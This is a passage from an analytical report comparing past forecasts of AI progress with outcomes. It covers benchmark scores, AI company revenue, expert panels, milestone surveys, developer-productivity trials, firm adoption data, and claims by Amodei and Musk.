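| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
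| OpenAI rates cybersecurity risk medium or higher | low | 60% chance | yes |
| OpenAI rates chemical, biological and nuclear risk high | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI rates persuasion risk high | medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI rates model autonomy medium or higher | low | 65% chance | yes |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
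| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change, usually by a wide margin. These respondents did much better than the Hypermind crowd did on MATH in 2022, and they were forecasting only slightly further ahead.

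The closest result was partly due to luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. That score already exceeded the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI puts the earlier group's median about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was nearly perfect because it fell between the two groups' medians of roughly 10% and 50%. If AI Digest had closed the survey a day before the announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have been the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts.

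Submission dates, which the organisers kept, also matter for judging individual forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, finished 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before o3.

Some of the outcomes are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and a rival model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. On FrontierMath, the 24% comes from OpenAI's own testing, while the final 40.7% comes from Epoch AI's, in which o3 had scored only about 19%.

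### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench too high

Cybench was the only benchmark on which respondents' forecasts were far off. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents left and found two likely causes. Some people had judged the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to keep good results quiet, because a high score on a hacking test invites scrutiny.

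AI Digest also told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Respondents who added an expected gain to the 35% figure therefore started 10 points too low. The median forecast implies a gain of 27 points from 35%, while the actual gain from 45% was 37 points. If respondents forecast this way, half of the 20-point miss came from the wrong starting point and half from underestimating progress.

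Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects in which a system passes a problem if its repair satisfies hidden tests. They expected a best score of 88%, but the actual figure was 80.9%. They had argued that the new reasoning models suited this kind of work, that companies were optimizing for the benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled by the result. It doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, since other analyses had found that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and 87% had been solved by at least one model.

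OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 that makes faulty problems a much better explanation. Its auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the actual result. A higher score is possible, because the auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the expected answer can pass an unfair test. This may be how models came to solve 87% between them. But a score of 88% would have required solving 440 problems, a few more than all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved between them.

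Respondents who predicted 88% may therefore have correctly predicted how well models would repair software but misjudged what the benchmark could measure. Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of this miss, and the audit further supports that advice.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

At the time of the survey, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Three of the four questions about these ratings resolved, all as "yes", and the median respondent had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score is 0.258, marginally worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would score. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' forecasting, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions about its own products as well as on what the products could do.

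The resolution of the second question is debatable. After OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025, AI Digest announced that it would not be able to settle the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risk, because the new scheme tracked that area differently. The final results count it as a "yes", and Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. Under that standard, a model rates high if it helps an expert develop a novel threat, or if it meaningfully helps someone with basic training create a known kind of threat. GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition, but many respondents had focused on the first and argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would not invent truly new threats.

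Specialists seem to have made a similar mistake. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biosecurity risks from language models. According to Epoch AI, the study found that superforecasters and biology experts had both drastically underestimated how much the models could help people. This error differs in kind from missing a benchmark score by a few points. A laboratory worker's need for help is hard to observe, and most biologists had little reason to test whether the newest models could meet it.

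### Splitting the revenue miss

The median respondent expected the three companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), and they reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had thought the question was about total revenue in 2025, which would be lower for a growing company. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly to the full year, and the rest were vague. Misreading probably explains little of the error.

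An outdated starting value probably accounts for a lot. The $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Suppose that respondents took the figure they were given and multiplied it by the growth they expected. The outcome then differs from the forecast by a product of two ratios:

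30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40)

The first ratio on the right is the error in the starting value. The second compares the real growth over the year, a factor of 4.75, with the growth that the median forecast implies, a factor of 3.40. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

0.642 = 0.309 + 0.333

On a logarithmic scale, about 48% of the miss comes from error in the starting value and 52% from underestimated growth. Logarithms are the better choice here because a split in dollars depends on which error is corrected first. Correcting the starting value first attributes 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall to it, while correcting growth first attributes 56% to it.

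This split assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion as their starting value, and some may not have. AI Digest had also told them that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion of revenue for 2025, so someone could have added an amount for the other two companies and arrived near $16 billion without using the $4.7 billion at all. A respondent who noticed the August date could also have allowed for the missing months. In either case, more of the error would have come from the growth forecast. Epoch AI found that many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, and even tripling the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion.

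The same people expected far too large a rise in public concern. They predicted that the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem would rise to 2%, and it rose to about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have missed by about a seventh as much. However, the whole rise amounts to only two extra respondents in a poll of 1,000 people. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number, though a few expected more than 5% because of lost jobs and fears about safety.

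The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that AI models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The results for benchmarks and public concern fit that remark, but those for revenue contradict it. Epoch AI attributes the worse results on impacts to forecasters having less good data to extrapolate. This is plausible for revenue, where one outdated figure may account for half of the error.

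Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 70% (Cybench) and 87% (SWE-bench Verified) of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Between 111 and 149 people gave valid ranges for each question, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents. They were not badly overconfident about benchmarks, which is an improvement on the very narrow distributions of 2021.

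Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the long run, since people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree completely about what high scores imply.

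AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion, and how much AI speeds up the work of people who use it. The survey closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions concern the end of the year, so it cannot be fully scored until 2027.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Persuasion Tournament, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to find out what leading specialists expect, which a survey of its publisher's own readers cannot show. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project in which the same people regularly give probabilities. The panel includes computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

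One early question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the answers from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, four or five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

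A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). One problem is worth almost 7 points, so the median forecast amounted to one more solved problem, but the actual increase was four. A true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% would be compatible with five out of 15. The question was about the best published score, so the forecast is still a clear miss, but the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much better the new model was at programming in general. The score itself is also uncertain. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 53% by the end of 2025. The website replaces its problems over time, so the two figures may refer to different sets.

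The panel's forecasts of the task horizon are more informative, because METR's measure has a long public history. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers given from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The questions used METR's 80% horizon, and the best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

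On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December and was close to the other two medians, with more than seven months to go.

The forecasts look like extrapolations of the slower of METR's two trends. A horizon of 1.5 hours in April grows to 3.5 hours by the end of December if it doubles every 207 days, and to about 11 hours if it doubles every 89 days. METR estimated those rates for the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon may not follow them exactly. Panellists may also have reached their numbers some other way. But the case for the faster rate had been public for three months by April 2026, and the median forecasts hardly reflect it.

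The forecast missed partly because it began from the wrong starting value. Panellists could not have avoided this error, because METR had evaluated Mythos Preview in March but had not yet published the result. If they had known the true starting value and multiplied it by the same growth factor, the median expert forecast would have been about 7 hours.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. If the horizon grew to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and continued at the same pace, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert therefore either expected progress to slow sharply or answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters expected faster progress than domain experts did, the reverse of the pattern in the Persuasion Tournament.

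Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared more of its forecasts with later data. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. He concludes that all three groups underestimated progress, experts somewhat less than superforecasters and the public.

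Like the early count of the Olympiad question, his count is biased toward underestimates, because an overestimate for the end of 2026 can't be confirmed until December. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading companies may turn out too high, but nobody can count it as a miss yet. Forecasts that have already been exceeded will remain misses, but underestimates will probably make up a smaller share of all misses once the year is over.

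In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked its panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. A group with unbiased forecasts should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so a long run of upward revisions would be evidence that its members keep starting too low. This is only one revision, so the Institute will need to repeat the question several times before anyone can tell whether the panellists have this bias.

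### The disputed scenario question

The Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. In its most quoted result, the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal, following up an objection by Yarrow Bouchard, showed that the experts had actually been asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030.

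The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also believes that 90% of the panel would recognize it if it happened, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The share of votes she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The Institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it scored her by the distance between forecast and result, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Readers wanted to know a different number, 23%. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had answered the simpler question by mistake, and nobody can now tell how many others did the same.

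The Institute corrected the report's wording but defended the survey's design. It argued that nobody could settle in 2030 whether progress had "really" been rapid, but that the panel's votes can be counted and the forecasts scored against them. Its researchers also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any individual's. titotal agrees that some questions should be scorable, and proposes asking for the plain probability as well. That seems right, since one extra line in the survey would have prevented the confusion.

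Bouchard's other complaint may be harder to answer. Even the slow scenario has household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. A panellist who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose, and the scenarios may have raised her other answers. The dispute concerns one of the report's 18 questions and does not affect the forecasts of benchmark scores, which can be checked against published numbers.

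### AI Impacts' milestones: "surprised" or "just right"?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about concrete milestones such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Two commentators who looked at these surveys in 2023 seemed to reach opposite verdicts. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, called the first survey "just right". Ajeya Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, answered "yes" when asked whether language models had taken experts by surprise.

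Alexander examined 32 AI milestones whose dates 352 researchers had forecast in 2016. He compared the year by which the median respondent saw an even chance of reaching each milestone with the year AI reached it, and found that six forecasts were too early and six too late. By 2023, AI had reached five of the 11 milestones expected by then and six of the 21 expected later, which is also roughly what good calibration would produce.

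Cotra also found the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated, but she noticed that progress in games and robotics came later than researchers expected, while progress in language and programming came sooner. Alexander's table shows the same pattern. The early arrivals include transcribing speech, writing simple programs and answering open-ended questions, while the overdue ones include laundry and the video game Angry Birds. In his total, the early and late errors offset each other. Cotra's verdict is about language models, so delays in tasks like laundry don't affect it.

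Cotra relies partly on the forecasting contests about MATH and MMLU and partly on remarks by researchers. Yoshua Bengio, for example, told a Senate committee that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Such admissions deserve some credit, because hindsight bias usually makes people forget that they were surprised. But they are a poor sample, since researchers who had expected ChatGPT were less interesting witnesses.

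Both commentators think the second survey went badly. AI Impacts repeated its questions in the summer of 2022, and by Alexander's count nine milestones then came earlier than their median dates and none came later. The lack of late milestones is uninformative, because the earliest median date was 2024 and so none could have been late by 2023. Better evidence is that eight of the nine came before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would be expected to come that early.

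The eight failures among the nine milestones were not all separate. AI had already reached three of the milestones before the survey began. AI Impacts had kept them on the list so that the two surveys would match, and some respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder. ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Those five count as one severe error, because a single product reached them all.

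Alexander suggests that one survey looked so good and the next so poor because respondents may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty and give the same number whenever they are asked. Someone who always says "about six years" for a moderately hard task will look prescient if asked in 2016 and foolish if asked in 2022. The energy industry has a similar joke that fusion power is always 30 years away, and Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, applies it to advanced AI. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's median date moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected if the researchers had held to fixed dates and the six expected if they had always given the same number of years.

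This habit would be especially harmful for forecasts of one to two years, which require knowing which tasks are nearly solved. The 2022 respondents could barely tell which ones were. They expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, and Alexander calculates a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their expected order for all the milestones and the actual order.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2016, researchers were asked about image tasks such as recognizing a kind of object from a single example. When asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of succeeding, they could give a much earlier date than their stated probabilities for a fixed year implied. In one case the median date for an even chance was 2020, but the median probability for 2026 was also 50%, a difference of six years between the two forecasts.

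AI Impacts has since run larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The researchers gave at least an even chance that AI could independently build a payment processing site or fine-tune a language model by 2028.

The next edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from the end of 2024. Todd reports that its median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. That was 30 years after the survey, the same interval as in Platt's law. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Mathematicians may take years to validate the solution, but if it is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

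## Trials and field data on the effects of AI, set against what was predicted

To judge whether AI has sped up a programmer's work, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it, which nobody can observe directly. They can estimate this with a randomised trial, in which chance decides when people may use AI. Such a trial also tests forecasters if they write down their predictions before the results are in. METR, which also measures task horizons, ran a trial of this kind in 2025.

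### Coding tools that slowed experts down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

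METR also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them small payments for predicting the result. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages come to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
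| No-change forecast | 100 |
| Measured | 119 |

All three groups predicted a speedup, but the developers slowed down, so a forecast of no change was more accurate than any of theirs. With only 16 developers, the confidence interval runs from 102 to 139 minutes, which means the slowdown could have been very small or large. Even 102 minutes is far from what any group predicted.

The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, since their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and using it for many hours hardly changed their minds. They did each job only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, checking the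 output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

The outside experts' error was partly understandable. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster at tasks that researchers had set. The experts' predictions of 38% and 39% are almost exactly halfway between those results. If the experts relied on these experiments, they averaged the available evidence sensibly, but it came from a different kind of work. In the experiment with the larger effect, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which has little in common with repairing a program of a million lines.

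There are good reasons not to generalise from the result. These developers knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add, and the AI tools often failed to meet their projects' high and sometimes unwritten standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to sign up. Becker and colleagues partly answer the concern about experience. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The researchers accept the other limitations, and say that AI might well greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is still a fair test of the experts' forecasts, because METR had told them what kind of work it was studying.

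### The trial that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) published the raw results in February, and they suggest that AI sped developers up instead of slowing them down. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

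METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. People who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took. The missing tasks are mostly those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger.

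In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would help.

In early 2025 the developers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and within about a year some of the same people were saving something like 18%. Their forecast still got the timing wrong, because they were predicting the effect of the tools they had in early 2025. The two intervals for these developers also overlap slightly, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

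When people refuse to give up a tool, researchers have difficulty testing its effect by comparing work done with and without it. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, such as the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, need the same comparison but lack it.

### What firms expected, and what they did

A trial can show what caused a change, but only for the people and work in it. To measure how many businesses use AI, the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes this survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In its first months with questions on AI, about 16% of the firms replied. Since September 2023 it has asked whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to be using AI within six months. The second answer is a forecast, which the Bureau checks by asking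 the first question again six months later.

In February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI, and 6.6% expected to by early autumn. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives growth rates for the following year which imply that about 5.7% used it in September 2024. The firms' forecast was therefore 0.9 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been only 0.3 points too low. A forecast that repeated the 1.7-point rise of the five months before February would have been 1.4 points too high.

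The firms predicted the next change much better. Nathan Goldschlag, one of Bonney's co-authors, points out that the share of firms planning to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still rising at its old pace. About six months later, actual use began to rise faster. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen finds that use at the end of June was in line with this. Extrapolating from past use could not have predicted the acceleration, but the managers who answered the survey knew their own firms' plans.

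Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", which excludes a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements. Since November 2025 it has asked about AI "in any of its business functions". The last readings on the old question, in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), were about 10% of firms using AI and 14% planning to. By the end of the year the new question gave about 18% and 21%. Because the wording changed, the 14% can't be checked against later use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms used AI in early May 2026, but most of the gap between that and the 14% probably comes from the new wording rather than from firms having been too cautious in their forecasts.

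The new question has since allowed one clean comparison of forecast and outcome. In January 2026, 17.7% of firms used AI, and firms expected the share to rise by 4.7 points within six months. By July it had risen by 4.0 points, to 21.7%. The national forecast was therefore only 0.7 points too high, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 4. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*, which reports these figures from an analysis by the office company WeWork, treats the result as a disappointment and notes that 28 of 48 states fell short of what their firms had projected. But about 24 states would have fallen short even if firms were right on average and the state figures were merely noisy.

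Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and lately close to expectations. Highfill and Samuels see a learning curve in this pattern, though the data cover only three years. According to the Bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average error was within 2 percentage points. An error of that size can exceed the whole expected change, which was 1.2 points in early 2024. However, TechInformed reports that finance and professional services recently underestimated the growth of their own use.

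The national forecast can also be accurate even when individual firms predict their own adoption wrongly. If one firm plans to adopt AI but never does, and another adopts it without having planned to, their errors cancel out in the national total.

Other surveys give very different levels. Allen reports that at the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are mostly compatible, because over half of firms have fewer than five employees, while large firms employ most people and use AI more. A forecaster who predicted that "most of American business" would be using AI by then was right or wrong depending on which survey is used to judge the forecast.

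Some pollsters ask only afterwards whether AI met expectations. In a poll of executives cited in The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*, 45% said returns on AI projects had been below what they expected, and 10% said above. No one had recorded those expectations beforehand, so hindsight bias may have hidden some of the disappointment.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He was talking about code in general, so the claim has to be judged against the whole industry and not just Anthropic, where the evidence is much more favourable to it.

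Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of the company's code written by Claude before February 2025 "in the low single digits". In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share across the company was between 70% and 90%. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Applied to Anthropic, the forecast of 90% by September 2025 was probably too high, but a forecast of no change would have been much further off.

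The evidence suggests that AI was nowhere near writing 90% of the industry's code by September 2025. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, and Fortune cites a study, published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Microsoft's figure predates the deadline, and the study's data may too, since academic studies often appear long after their data were collected. But Goldschlag's figures show that in November 2025 more than six in ten businesses in the information sector, which includes software publishers, did not use AI for any purpose, though many of them are tiny and write little code.

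Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code would be weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If humans still wrote exactly as many lines as before and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be seven-eighths, or 87.5%, without replacing any of the code that people used to write. The extra code might be valuable, or much of it might be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic itself says lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

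A company's own figures are often the first sign of a change and the most detailed data outsiders have. But the figures have no comparison group, the company decides what to count and when to publish, and Anthropic sells the product it is reporting on.

### Two years from self-driving

In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that complete autonomy was about two years away. In January 2016 he added that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York. That October he promised that a Tesla would drive itself coast to coast by the end of 2017. Tesla did not make the drive that year, and its customers still had to watch the road long afterwards.

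Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, announced in November 2017 that it was testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in a suburb of Phoenix. It opened a driverless taxi service there to the public in October 2020 and now carries passengers in several American cities. So "some car will drive on some public streets without a driver within two years" was a good forecast in December 2015, but "anyone will be able to buy a car that drives itself anywhere" was a very bad one. Musk was speaking about Tesla, so Waymo's progress does not make his claim correct.

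### Why effects lag behind abilities, and sometimes overtake them

*Reliability* comes first. Suppose a job takes a programmer *m* minutes by hand. With AI she spends *c* minutes writing instructions and checking the output, which is good enough to use with probability *p*. If it is not, she does the job herself. Her expected time is

*c* + (1 − *p*) *m*

which is less than *m* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*m*. If the job takes an hour by hand and the instructions and checking take half an hour, AI saves time only when it succeeds more than half the time. At a success rate of 40% the job takes 66 minutes on average, 10% longer than by hand. At 60% it takes 54 minutes, 10% less. Benchmark scores can therefore rise for years while the tool is still a waste of her time, and then one further improvement makes it worth using. A newcomer who would need two hours for the same job already gains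 at 40%, because the average falls from 120 minutes to 102. The numbers are invented, but they fit two of METR's findings. Developers slowed down more on jobs they knew well, and the returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it as the tools improved.

The threshold is far higher for a taxi. A car that handles 99% of journeys without help still needs a driver on board for the other 1%, so the company saves almost nothing in wages until it can remove the driver, when the saving comes all at once.

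Reorganising the work takes longer than buying the tool. If a change to a program takes four days to write and two days for a colleague to review, halving the writing time cuts the total from six days to four. But if every programmer submits twice as many changes and reviewers read no faster, the review queue grows and cancels the time saved. Something like this seems to be happening. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. The data come from ordinary work without random assignment, so something other than AI may have contributed.

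Earlier technologies needed far more rebuilding. Goldschlag cites a history of factory electrification in which electric motors took 45 years after their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) notes that about 13 years passed between the economist Robert Solow's quip that computers were missing from the productivity statistics and a consensus on the question.

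Regulation greatly affected the use of driverless taxis but hardly affected the use of coding assistants. A programmer can start using an assistant the day it comes out, while a driverless taxi company needs permits. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A forecaster who had judged the technology perfectly could still have been wrong about the taxi service.

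Price works like reliability, in that a small drop may take a use from almost no buyers to many if it then costs less than it saves. In a survey of manufacturers summarised by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), the main obstacles to AI in 2021 were cost, the lack of a clear use and a lack of skilled staff. A cheaper model removes the cost obstacle but not the other two.

The same thresholds explain how effects can outrun forecasts. Once a use becomes reliable and cheap enough, it does so for thousands of customers in the same month, and software companies don't have to build a factory for each of them. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the three AI companies' revenue to reach about half of what it did, yet over roughly the same period the share of American firms using AI rose by only about four percentage points. Revenue also depends on how much each customer buys, so a forecast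 based on the number of users would have missed the effect of heavier use. Allen suggests that very heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

These steps help explain why executives can report small effects so far and still expect larger ones. *Firm Data on AI* covers almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% of their firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. For the next three, the executives predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees predict that it will raise employment by 0.5%. At least one of the employment forecasts will be wrong, and because both are on record, they can be checked against what happens.

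### Amara's law

People discussing AI often quote the saying that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The saying is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California.

The first half of the saying holds for only some of these cases. Musk, Amodei, the economists, the machine-learning experts and METR's developers all expected too much too soon. American firms did too in 2023 and early 2024, but they were about right in 2025 and 2026. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected much too little revenue. Applying the saying as a rule and marking down every one-year forecast would have improved the forecasts for cars but worsened the one for revenue. Knowing whether a use had already passed its threshold of reliability and price would have helped more.

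The Census figures roughly fit Amara's law, which says that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In February 2024 firms expected their use of AI to grow by 1.2 percentage points in six months, and it grew by about 0.3. Growth of 1.2 points every six months would have brought use to 9.0% by late summer 2025, and the actual figure for September was about 9.6%. The expected pace was therefore too fast over six months and slightly too slow over eighteen. This is a weak example, because nobody asked the firms about eighteen months and the 9.0% only extends their six-month forecast arithmetically.

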